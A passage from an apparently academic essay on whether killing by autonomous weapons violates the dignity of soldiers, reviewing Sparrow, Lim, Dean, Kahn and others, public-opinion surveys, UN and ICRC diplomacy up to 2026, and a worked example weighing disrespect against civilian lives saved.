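One complaint, at grade 4, is that a victim cannot plead with a machine. Haiden replies that a machine could be built to stop when people throw down their arms, and that surrendering to it might be safer and less degrading than surrendering to men who may abuse their prisoners. This is a good answer about surrender, because the law protects a soldier who surrenders and designers can build a machine to give him that protection. It doesn't answer the complaint about pleading, because a soldier who pleads is asking for something to which he has no right and needs somebody to hear him, though nobody can hear him in (b) or (c)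 either.

Haiden's other example is a newspaper that sends a critic with no feeling for music to review a piano recital. She does her work conscientiously, yet he thinks the newspaper has wronged the pianist. He adds that the pianist may be delighted, because the critic is widely read, so the meaning of the act depends on which aspect we consider. The comparison is also weak because the choice of critic is insulting only if appreciating music is part of a critic's job. To apply the example to war, we would have to suppose that appreciating the victim's life is part of killing him properly, which is the point in dispute.

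### If a machine had what is missing

Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, puts the burden of proof on those who make the dignity objection. If they simply assert that death by machine is disrespectful, they assume what they need to prove. They have to name a difference between humans and machines and give independent evidence that it bears on respect. Lim thinks Asaro's observation that the laws of war presuppose human fighters does not help, because it leaves open what about being human makes killing by humans permissible.

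Lim considers emotion the most natural candidate for what a machine's decision might lack. Johnson and Axinn argued that a robot without emotions cannot realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. Lim discusses four replies and doubts the first, Birnbacher's claim that victims do not care whether their killer understands the value of life. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man's whole life is a television programme without his knowledge, and Lim thinks this humiliates him even while he is content. A victim's dignity could likewise depend on facts about the killer that the victim never learns.

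The second reply is that soldiers differ in how much they feel and rarely have time to feel it in battle. This is again the problem of a capacity that goes unused. The third is that emotions also cause wrongful killing. Lim cites the American helicopter gunner in Iraq who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun in July 2007. Lim adds that a soldier who kills to save himself can hardly respect his victim, whom he sees as little more than an obstacle. Nagel's machine-gunner also kills to save himself, but Nagel seems right that he treats his enemy as a person. The helicopter case shows that strong feeling can distort judgement, but not that a killer without feelings shows respect.

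Lim's last reply is that machines may one day have emotions. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and he sees no reason in principle why feeling should require a biological brain. The comparison works if an emotion, like flight, is defined by what something does, but less well if an emotion has to be felt. Misselhorn thinks that machines can already be moral agents in a functional sense, because they can process moral information and act on it, yet they feel neither compassion nor guilt. A weapon that only behaved as if it felt regret would not satisfy Haiden's version of the objection, and there is no agreed test for telling such behaviour from real regret.

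Suppose a machine did have a conscious life, understood death and acted for reasons. Most of the arguments from dignity depend on what a weapon can understand or feel, though none depends on how accurate it is. Skerker and his co-authors say that soldiers give up their claims to agents who can weigh moral reasons, not to human beings as such, so their objection would no longer apply. Nor would the objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, although the machine could then kill for wrong ones. Heyns would have to withdraw his claim that machines can never understand the importance of life.

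Even if the machine were conscious, Leveringhaus's objection would still apply unless the army allowed it to refuse to fire. A conscious weapon that could not refuse would give the soldier it targets no more chance of mercy than an unconscious one, and, as Robillard warned, we might also be wronging the weapon.

Asaro could keep his objection, because he insists that those who decide about people's rights must be human, however well a machine performs. But he would need to explain why being human matters apart from anything humans can do. He might say that a legal order belongs to a community whose members answer to one another for their decisions. That is a plausible reason for citizens to insist on human judges, but a weaker one in war, because the commander who sends the weapon belongs to a different community from the soldier in the trench and does not answer to him.

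## Whether shared attitudes can make killing by machine disrespectful

Asaro, Heyns and others who think a machine's decision to kill lacks something have to name what it lacks and show that the soldier had a claim to it. Sparrow has a second argument that doesn't require this. It applies if the weapon is only the commander's tool, so that the commander does stand in a relation to the soldier he kills. Sparrow argues that this relation is disrespectful because most people understand sending a robot to kill someone as disrespectful.

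### What convention settles

Nagel accepted that respect is partly a matter of convention, and Sparrow builds on this. Whether a guard treats a prisoner humanely depends partly on what people at the time regard as humane. The clearest example is the mutilation of a dead enemy, which is a war crime even though it causes him no suffering. Sparrow thinks it is wrong because it expresses contempt for the dead man's humanity.

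Societies differ over which acts express that contempt. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat them, what they would take to burn theirs. Both groups were horrified. They agreed that the dead should be honoured and disagreed only about how. Sparrow holds that this shared duty is much less open to revision than the customs that determine how people fulfil it.

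He thinks public hostility to autonomous weapons reveals a similar custom. He believes most people already feel strongly that sending a robot to kill a human being expresses profound disrespect for the value of an individual life. To expose someone to death by robot is to "treat them like vermin". If this is what killing by robot means, the commander in (d) disrespects the soldier whatever he privately feels, just as a mourner who sits on the coffin insults the dead even if he doesn't mean to.

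The argument avoids two difficulties that rival arguments face. The soldier does not have to know what killed him for the killing to be disrespectful, since mutilating a corpse is disrespectful even though the corpse can't know about it. Sparrow also does not have to show that the commander engages less with the soldier than the artillery officer in (b) does. Sparrow only needs people to see contempt in killing by robot but not in killing by shell, just as someone can take offence at a raised middle finger without explaining how it differs from a raised forefinger.

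Sparrow wants a treaty to put this attitude into law. Some critics call a ban premature because nobody can compare these weapons with existing ones until armies have used them. Sparrow replies that this objection has little force, because the ban would concern what using the weapons expresses, not their effects. He admits that it is unsettling to declare weapons evil in themselves by treaty, since people are supposed to recognise such weapons without one. But he points out that people argued for years over chemical weapons before accepting that they were evil in themselves.

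### Opinion and moral truth

Jenkins and Purves concede that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they point out that many things sway public opinion and only some bear on what is right. Ethicists should therefore not let opinion decide the matter, especially when nobody has found a robust moral difference between the new weapon and the old ones.

They are right about opinions on whether an act is wrong. If most people in a country approve of slavery, they are mistaken. But the meaning of a gesture depends on what people take it to mean. If everyone in a country understands a raised middle finger as an insult, they can't all be wrong about that. So the reply succeeds if the public is judging whether autonomous weapons are wrong, but not if it is saying what using them would express. Sparrow needs evidence about what people think their use would express.

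Dean also thinks Jenkins and Purves go too far, and he uses two invented cases to show where. In the first, a nation at war begs its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent, because its traditions hold that only people of its own race are worthy opponents. Dean thinks this plea should carry no weight because it comes from a racist ideal. In the second, the nation asks its enemy not to use ammunition containing copper, which its religion regards as a contamination of the soul. If ammunition without copper worked equally well, Dean thinks the enemy would have some moral reason to use it, even if the belief is mere superstition. A convention can therefore matter without a good justification, although a sufficiently bad justification can disqualify it.

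The aversion to robots is more like the aversion to copper than like the racist request, which insults the soldiers it would exclude. A request to keep robots away insults nobody, at least while robots have no feelings or standing of their own.

The copper case also raises the question of whose conventions count. Dean goes by the beliefs of the people under attack, which seems reasonable, as they are the ones who will die. But then the attitudes of the commander's own public are weak evidence of whether he disrespects the soldier in the trench. Sparrow might answer that the attacker's conventions count too, since a man who abuses a foreigner in words the foreigner cannot understand has still insulted him. Either way, we need to know how at least one of the two societies at war understands the act, and we can't learn that from an average of world opinion.

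### How serious the disrespect would be

Dean accepts that Sparrow has found a real reason against autonomous weapons, but thinks it is fairly weak. He distinguishes two things that people call respect. Foundational respect is respect for persons as such, which many philosophers treat as the basis of most or all moral duties. Darwall's recognition respect is one version of it. Symbolic respect means following a society's conventions about respectful behaviour. It matters because of foundational respect, so it often has to give way to other duties with the same source, such as the duty to prevent deaths.

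His simplest example is a society with a convention against touching strangers with the left hand. Visitors show respect by following it, but nobody should follow it if dragging a stranger from a burning car takes both hands. Similarly, an army may use copper bullets if they would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Soldiers follow strict conventions of deference to rank, but they should disobey a superior who orders them to break the rules of war.

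These examples show that some symbolic duties are weak, and Dean does not claim that every other moral consideration outweighs them. Other symbolic duties are strong. At the siege of Nicaea in 1097, crusaders catapulted the heads of dead Turkish soldiers into the city to frighten the garrison. Convention helps to determine what counts as an outrage against the dead, but most of us today would condemn this even if it shortened the siege a little. The crusaders expressed the view that the dead men were worth nothing, whereas a man who touches a stranger with the wrong hand expresses bad manners at most.

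How serious it is to break a convention therefore depends largely on what breaking it expresses. If people take killing by robot to mean that its victims are vermin, the disrespect is grave, and Dean's comparison with the left hand is misleading. If they only find the practice cold or distasteful, he is probably right that the reason against it is weak.

Dean also changes who is disrespected. On Sparrow's account it is the soldier, because the commander's choice of weapon expresses contempt for him. Dean writes that flouting a widespread attitude disrespects the people who hold it, by implying that their feelings are unimportant. A government that ignored its own citizens' revulsion would wrong them, and it might make amends by debating the matter properly or giving them a vote, but neither would answer the soldier's complaint. Dean judges the reason weak, which seems right about the citizens'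 complaint, but the soldier's could be much stronger.

### What people say when asked

Sparrow's main evidence was a 2013 survey in which the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans about robotic weapons that choose their own targets and fire with no human involved. Of those who answered, 39 per cent strongly opposed such weapons and 16 per cent somewhat opposed them. Carpenter did not ask for reasons. Dean notes that some respondents may have doubted the technology, rejected all war, or disliked the idea of rich armies gaining a greater advantage over poor ones. Sparrow's reading, that the opponents saw a profound disrespect for human life, goes well beyond these answers.

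The polling company Ipsos did ask for reasons in a later survey of adults in 28 countries, conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and published in 2021. Of those questioned, 41.9 per cent strongly opposed the weapons and 19.4 per cent somewhat opposed them. Among these opponents, 66.2 per cent agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about 41 per cent of everyone questioned, which is less than a majority.

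Even those who chose this reason may not have been thinking of disrespect. They might think machines should not be allowed to kill because nobody can punish a machine, or because killing ought to be hard for the people who order it. Dean also sees a risk of circularity, since saying that a practice crosses a moral line comes close to saying that it is wrong because it is wrong.

Experiments suggest that many people's opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. Michael Horowitz reported two experiments with American respondents in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents became significantly more willing to have the United States develop the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to see them used when this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and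 Marek Vranka tested the appeal to dignity more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment with a large American sample. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that people who worried about violations of human dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

Sparrow has a partial answer to these results. People may support something they find disrespectful if they think the benefits are large enough. Respondents who accepted autonomous weapons to protect their own troops may have reasoned this way, and a question about support can't reveal whether they did. But the finding about errors weakens his reply to those who call a ban premature. If people's attitudes depend on how accurate they think the weapons are, experience of the weapons in use could well change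 those attitudes.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most recent large survey, which covers more countries than the experiments and more uses of artificial intelligence than the earlier polls. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They rated how appropriate they found six military uses, from analysing satellite images to an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last received the lowest rating in every country. Support also fell more when the human was removed from a lethal task than from a non-lethal one.

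Yet in eight of the nine countries, the average respondent did not reject the autonomous weapon. The average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defence system attacking "enemy units", which probably sounds milder than a weapon that searches four square kilometres for men to kill. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have drawn stronger moral objections.

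Jungherr and colleagues measured those objections separately, by asking how strongly people agreed with statements, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly were hardly less favourable to the six uses overall, but they rated the autonomous weapon lower. This association was much weaker (standardised coefficient −0.17) than the one with the belief that artificial intelligence benefits society (0.74). The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs confirming.

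If there were a settled convention that killing by robot degrades its victims, we would expect people's objections to depend less on whether they think the weapons are useful, just as their horror at the mutilation of a corpse does not depend much on whether they think knives are useful. The survey does show that people in nine very different countries are uneasy about machines killing without supervision, and a convention could grow out of this unease. But a convention also requires people to expect one another to share their understanding of the act, and respondents to these surveys gave only their own views. The 2026 survey also left out Ukraine and Russia, whose soldiers are among the most likely to face such weapons.

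### What international leaders have asked for

The actions of governments and international bodies may be better evidence of a convention than opinion polls, because a convention appears in what people demand of one another. The law of war may give shared attitudes a role. Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, civilians and combatants whom no treaty protects still have the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Sparrow mentions the clause as a possible legal basis for a ban.

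Some international leaders do use language that expresses revulsion. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, called in May 2025 for a treaty banning "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" weapons. In ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric warned against accepting a world in which "machines can choose who lives and who dies". Pope Francis appealed more directly to dignity in June 2024, when he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices that artificial intelligence makes. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), his successor, Leo XIV, has also called for strong and binding rules.

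All of these statements call for human control, but none requires the person in control to consider sparing anyone (grade 3) or to give the target a chance to answer (grade 4). Spoljaric's demand that humans "retain control of life and death decisions" could be read as grade 2, which would require a human to decide about each person who dies. But that reading would also forbid shelling a trench full of unseen soldiers, which the ICRC does not propose to ban.

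The ICRC's detailed proposals support this interpretation. In August 2026, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC 2026). These rules would forbid the killing in (d) but allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with three men inside, even though nobody had considered those men any more than the soldier in the trench. If the rules were meant to secure personal engagement, the tank crew would have as good a claim to it as the soldier.

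Sparrow can explain the difference more easily, because a machine that hunts human beings as such may seem to treat them as vermin in a way that one that attacks tanks does not. But the need to protect civilians would also explain the difference, because software is less likely to mistake a bus for a tank than to mistake a farmer with a spade for an armed man.

### Whether dignity reached the experts' text

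The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, does not contain the word "dignity". In it, the group repeats the Martens clause and asks states to ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations and that those in command give "due regard for ethical considerations".

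The experts adopted their final text by consensus in early September 2026, and it omits that last phrase, the reference to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained a few days later that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The final text does affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment.

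The December draft describes such control in more detail, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide it, commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and they should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or rely on it to disable itself. The commander in (d) has already set a target description, an area and a time limit. If he also capped the number of strikes and kept the ability to deactivate the weapon, he could meet all these conditions without thinking about any particular soldier. The draft also advises states to restrict the weapons to military objects, which might rule out his attack, but its stated reason is to reduce harm to civilians and their property.

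Several governments want even this control to remain flexible. Türkiye stated, in another United Nations transcript, that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told the September meeting that states should choose their own forms of control. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States sought flexibility over how people exercise judgment. So the experts are asking for something close to grade 1, with practical limits on when and where a weapon may operate.

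### The votes of 2026

In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In December 2024, the full Assembly had voted 166 to three for an earlier resolution, with 15 abstentions, and neither the United States nor Israel voted against it. The two resolutions called for different things, so the change in votes does not show that attitudes to the weapons themselves have hardened.

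The review conference in Geneva the following month worked by consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block a decision. An Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner says that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules. But some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the experts' two-year mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reports.

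The 163 votes show that most governments want rules, but they are weaker evidence that most governments think using these weapons insults enemy soldiers. A country that cannot build the weapons has a strategic reason to restrain countries that can. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that, before the conference, the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability, about machines making complex legal assessments, and about the weapons reaching armed groups and criminals. A government could share all these concerns without believing that it is disrespectful for a machine to kill a correctly identified soldier.

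The states that voted no also do not behave as states usually do towards an established convention of respect. When soldiers mutilate the dead, their governments generally deny it, punish it or call it an aberration. Russia openly told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could help reduce the harm done in war. A convention can exist even if some people break it, but it is harder to claim that one exists when major military powers do not acknowledge it.

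Sparrow concedes in a note that the attitude he relies on may not last. If the campaign for a ban fails and autonomous weapons become a familiar part of war, public revulsion may fade, as it did with artillery and submarines, and his argument would no longer hold. He thinks outrage is more likely to grow, because people have social and psychological incentives to maintain the distinction between humans and robots. But his concession uncomfortably implies that an army could eventually remove the disrespect by using the weapons so often that people stopped seeing any. Conventions do change in this way, and many words that were once shocking no longer offend anybody. A soldier killed by such a weapon this year might therefore have a complaint that a soldier killed in the same way twenty years later would not.

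## Weighing disrespect against lives saved

Suppose the killing in (d) does disrespect the soldier, either because nobody engaged with him or because people understand such a killing as an insult. The commander might still be permitted to use the weapon if every other way of taking the trench would kill more civilians. That depends on whether the disrespect forbids the weapon outright or is a reason against using it that the civilians' lives could outweigh.

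### Absolute and pro tanto wrongs

If the wrong is absolute, no number of lives saved can justify it. Heyns seems to take this view of fully autonomous weapons. A pro tanto wrong can be outweighed, as when I break a promise to meet you for lunch because I stop to help at a car crash. I have acted rightly, but I still owe you an explanation. An intermediate position, which some philosophers hold about torture, is that saving a few lives cannot outweigh the wrong but saving a great many can.

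Writers on autonomous weapons do not always say which kind of wrong they mean. Skerker and colleagues define a deontological objection as one that would count against the weapons even if using them would win a just war with the fewest deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. They then say such an objection would prohibit the weapons in that case. But an objection can count against an act without prohibiting it, as the example of the broken promise shows. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether such objections should outweigh the good the weapons might do.

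The absolute reading is hard to accept in extreme cases. Suppose an autonomous gun guards a mountain pass, its radio link has failed, and armed men are coming through the pass to massacre the two thousand people in the town below. If killing without engagement is absolutely wrong, the townspeople should have switched the gun off before the link failed, even if they had no other defence. Murder and torture are the usual candidates for absolute prohibition, and both do terrible harm to people who are helpless or threaten nobody. But a rifleman could justifiably kill the men in the pass, so an absolutist has to explain how lack of engagement alone could be as serious as murder. Kant's claim that persons have a worth above all price doesn't explain it, because the people in the town have that worth too.

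### The case for the more accurate weapon

Arkin holds that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. It does not get angry when a comrade dies, and it may have better sensors and combine reports from many sources more quickly. IEEE Spectrum adds that a machine working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and that its presence alone might make them behave better.

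Arkin also relies on a 2006 survey by a US Army mental health team in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating them. The survey is a good reason to worry about soldiers' conduct, but we can't infer from it how a machine would have behaved in the same conditions.

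In their reply to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves consider a case where it would be permissible to send soldiers, but an autonomous weapon could be expected to kill fewer civilians. They think sending the weapon is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. On this view, an army respects civilians by choosing the weapon more likely to spare them, so it does not have to choose between respecting people and saving them.

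This is right about the civilians. But respect for one person does not cancel disrespect for another. If a doctor humiliates one patient to reach a second more quickly, the first can still complain, even if the doctor treats the second very well. Likewise, if the soldier in the trench has a claim to engagement, his enemies do not satisfy that claim by taking care to protect the families in the next village, although protecting them may justify overriding it.

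In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Erich Riesen adds reasons that concern the soldiers on both sides. He argues that the reasons for developing these weapons are strong enough to count against a ban now, though he does not argue that armies should use them all things considered. He extends the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its troops to unnecessary risk of death, applying it to trauma and guilt as well. If a machine would spare soldiers these burdens and obey the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled weapons do, he thinks the state ought to use it unless there are weightier objections.

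Riesen's most interesting argument is that machines could spare enemy soldiers. Disarming or capturing people is often too dangerous for soldiers to attempt, but an army that sends a machine risks only money. He cites John Canning's hope for a "dream-machine" that would attack weapons instead of the people carrying them. An enemy soldier would surely prefer a machine that destroyed his rifle and left him alive to a rifleman who gave him full consideration and then shot him. But as Riesen accepts, a remotely piloted machine could do the same, so this is mainly an argument for sending machines in place of people, not for letting machines choose targets.

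### Sparrow's answers

Sparrow thinks Arkin should compare the machine with full compliance with the rules that protect civilians, not with how soldiers actually behave. If troops in a certain kind of battle typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, a soldier who deliberately or negligently killed two for every ten could not defend himself by saying that he had done better than average. Sparrow holds that we owe innocent people full compliance. Soldiers can always refrain from aiming at civilians, so we may expect perfect compliance from them even though they seldom achieve it. An army that sends a machine it knows will break the rules can defend itself only by claiming that only the number of civilian dead matters.

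Sparrow's argument depends on two senses of "expect". When we say we expect soldiers to comply, we mean that we demand it and may punish them if they fail, not that we predict they will. A headmistress can demand that the school bus driver keep to the speed limit, but if she knows he never does, her demand will not protect the children, and she should hire someone else if she can. A commander who predicts that his troops will kill four civilians in breach of the rules cannot excuse himself by saying he told them not to.

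Sparrow is right that a weapon is not acceptable just because it performs better than troops do on average. Perhaps neither the troops nor the machine should attack. The rules of war also distinguish between civilians whom someone targets, even through negligence, and civilians who die as an unavoidable side effect of a proportionate attack. But if the troops and the machine would both comply fully with those rules and differ only in their side effects, his standard gives no reason to prefer the one that kills more people.

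Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that such a preference is not meaningful consent. These civilians may have done nothing to cause the war, and an army is in effect telling them that it will either risk their lives with machines or threaten them with heavily armed teenagers. Choosing the machines may be rational, but that choice doesn't justify the army in using them.

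If the attack is unjust, this reply is decisive, just as a robber gains no right to your wallet because you prefer losing it to being shot. If the attack is justified and would go ahead anyway, the army is no longer threatening the civilians with a wrong to make them agree. Their preference then matters as evidence about which method is better for them. Sparrow allows that critics who say they care about these people's rights should find it unsettling to ignore what they want, but he thinks any force in the argument comes from the lives saved and not from consent, which seems correct. In any case, the civilians could consent only to risks to themselves and could not waive a claim that belongs to the soldier.

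### Two ways to reject the dignity objection

In 2021, the philosopher Garry Young distinguished two replies to the dignity objection. His weak rebuttal is that even if killing by robot is an affront to the soldier's dignity, a great enough good could outweigh that wrong. His strong rebuttal is that there is no affront.

Young thinks the weak rebuttal is vulnerable, though not fatally, to the charge that the weapons would cause unnecessary suffering. The laws of war forbid weapons that do so, and the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, described such suffering as harm greater than is unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives. Once we admit that killing by robot adds an affront to the death, an opponent can say that the affront is extra harm of this kind, because the rifleman in (a) would have taken the soldier out of the fight without it.

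One answer is that the law was written with wounds in mind, such as those from expanding bullets, and that the soldier in (d) suffers no more than the soldier in (a). But an opponent might say that indignity should count as well as pain. A better answer is that the affront is unnecessary only if the army could have achieved its aim, and spared as many civilians, without it. The charge therefore succeeds if a rifleman would do as well, in which case the army should send him, but it fails if sending riflemen would lead to civilian deaths, because the affront is then necessary to save those lives.

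If the strong rebuttal is right, there is nothing to weigh, and only the weapons' effects matter. Whether it is right depends on what dignity requires and what a machine's decision lacks. Young separately argues that a robot need not give its victim an undignified death, because a person can keep his dignity in the face of indignity, as Socrates did when he calmly drank the hemlock. But how someone bears an affront doesn't show whether others wronged him. Socrates's composure did not excuse the Athenians who condemned him, and a man killed instantly by a hidden weapon has no chance to show composure.

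### Kahn's alternative to prohibition

Leonard Kahn argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that concern for dignity sometimes forbids an army to use autonomous weapons, sometimes permits it and sometimes even requires it, depending on the circumstances and especially on how good the technology is. He calls this position Weak Restrictionism.

Kahn supports his argument with three invented cases about an officer, Gamma, who is fighting a just war and needs to capture a position. In the first, the only troops available are likely to attack civilians, but Gamma also has advanced autonomous weapons that can tell civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks Gamma may use them. In the second, capturing the position will also prevent the enemy from committing large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians, and Kahn thinks Gamma must use them. The third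 case shows that the argument does not depend on bad soldiers. Gamma now has disciplined troops who would probably obey the rules, but the weapons are even better at telling civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks Gamma must still use the weapons if there are no reasons against it.

Opponents will object that using the machines expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers. Kahn answers with what he calls the Priority Hypothesis, that someone who can prevent either a basic or a non-basic violation of dignity, but not both, must prevent the basic one. Basic violations, such as enslavement, damage people's most fundamental abilities to direct their own lives. Kahn counts contempt as only a non-basic violation and the failure to protect civilians as well as possible as a basic one, so in his view protecting the civilians takes priority.

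The hypothesis leaves almost no room for trade-offs, since a single civilian's claim to protection would take priority over even a thousand soldiers' complaints about contempt. This may be right, but it depends on how Kahn sorts the cases. By his test, mutilating a dead enemy violates only non-basic dignity, because it cannot stop the dead man from directing his life, yet many people regard it as one of the gravest forms of disrespect. Conversely, an officer's choice of a slightly less accurate weapon is bad because it exposes civilians to greater risk, but it seems excessive to class it with enslaving them as a violation of dignity. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, Dean (2022) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that preventing deaths often outweighs symbolic respect.

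### A worked example

Suppose an army must take a village defended by twelve enemy soldiers. Its infantry would kill all twelve, deciding about each of them individually, and would also kill four civilians. An autonomous weapon would kill the same twelve soldiers but only one civilian. To rule out the more accurate weapon, the disrespect of using it would have to be serious enough to outweigh saving three civilians.

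Let *w* be the wrong of killing one soldier without engagement, beyond the wrong of the killing itself, as a fraction of the badness of a civilian's death. The machine adds twelve such wrongs and saves three lives, so it is preferable when 12*w* < 3, or *w* < 0.25. Anyone who would send the infantry has to believe that the lack of engagement with four soldiers, who will die either way, is at least as bad as a civilian's death.

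That is a demanding belief. If you were one of the sixteen people in the village who may die, but didn't know which, the infantry would certainly kill you, while the machine would leave you three chances in sixteen of surviving. I expect nearly everyone would choose the machine, but the soldiers, who know who they are, gain nothing from it. The thought experiment suggests that *w* is small but doesn't show that it is zero.

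The result also depends on several assumptions, and the table shows how the limit moves when some of them change.

| Change to the example | The machine is preferable when | Limit on *w* |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12*w* < 3 | 0.25 |
| The infantry would kill eight of the twelve with machine-gun fire, without picking them out | 4*w* < 3 | 0.75 |
| Each soldier's complaint counts for half because he is liable to attack | 6*w* < 3 | 0.5 |
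| The machine kills two civilians instead of one | 12*w* < 2 | About 0.17 |
| The machine kills three civilians | 12*w* < 1 | About 0.08 |
| The machine kills four civilians | 12*w* < 0 | Never preferable |

The discount for liability is the most doubtful of these changes. If a soldier who is liable to attack keeps his dignity, it is unclear why liability should reduce his claim to respect. Someone who had already set *w* low because the victims are combatants would also count that fact twice by halving *w* for liability.

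Mistakes about accuracy matter more. Suppose the commander thinks the machine will probably kill one civilian, but there is a one-in-four chance that it has a fault and will kill five. On average it will kill two, so the limit falls to about 0.17. If the chance of a fault is one in two, the average is three and the limit falls to about 0.08. Copies of the same software may also share a fault, so an army that sends a hundred machines could repeat one error in a hundred villages, whereas a hundred infantry units would probably make different errors.

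The sum also compares only two options. If the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft could take the village, decide about each soldier, and kill only one civilian, the army should send the aircraft even if *w* is tiny. The sum also ignores everything outside the village. Counting deaths among the attacking infantry would usually strengthen the case for the machine, but Sparrow fears that governments will go to war more readily when their own troops are safe, and Young notes that the enemy may build more powerful weapons in response. Riesen replies in the Blog of the APA that Sparrow's worry applies to every technology that makes war safer for those who fight it, and that how much it matters is an empirical question. That is true, but a weapon that saves three people in one village could still lead to more deaths overall.

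An absolutist rejects the whole calculation because he thinks he may not do certain acts, whatever they would prevent, much as Nagel's absolutist will not murder one person to stop someone else from murdering two. If he instead gave *w* an enormous value, he would have to kill one soldier without engagement whenever that would prevent two other such killings. On this view, the commander who sends the infantry still treats the civilians' deaths as important, but refuses one way of preventing them. The absolutist must still show that killing a liable soldier without engagement is one of these forbidden acts.

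Someone can also reject the addition without being an absolutist, because the twelve affronts happen to twelve different people. Philosophers influenced by T. M. Scanlon would compare complaints one at a time, setting one civilian's complaint about losing her life against one soldier's complaint about how he was killed. The civilian's complaint is stronger as long as *w* is less than 1, however many soldiers there are. So rejecting the addition does not necessarily help the dignity objection.

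### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The figures of four civilians and one are invented, and the case for weighing disrespect against lives saved depends on whether real weapons perform close to those figures. In July 2022, Kahn accepted that there were few if any contexts in which one could reasonably expect autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

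Later evidence on weapons that select their own targets is limited. We cannot calculate a rate from a list of accidents without knowing how many attacks there have been and how many hit soldiers. The Russian strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is evidence that these weapons can kill civilians, but not that they do so more often than soldiers would.

There is better evidence that human control can go badly wrong. In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in the Kherson region of Ukraine, where drone operators had followed civilians on camera and then attacked them. Those operators decided about individuals and could have spared them. This supports Arkin's low opinion of human conduct in war, but it doesn't show that a machine would have protected anyone. Commanders who wanted civilians dead could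 have given the machine a target description that included them.

Other accounts concern the people and software around the weapon. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* is an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons. It locates the real risks less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. If so, comparing machines with unaided soldiers may soon be out of date, because soldiers will be attacking targets proposed by software. Commanders' priorities also matter, because even an accurate weapon will not spare many civilians if its users set it to attack on weak evidence. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, from the campaigning site Antiwar.com, reports that the US military will soon have a command for autonomous warfare,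 and that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has overseen the dismantling of efforts to reduce harm to civilians.

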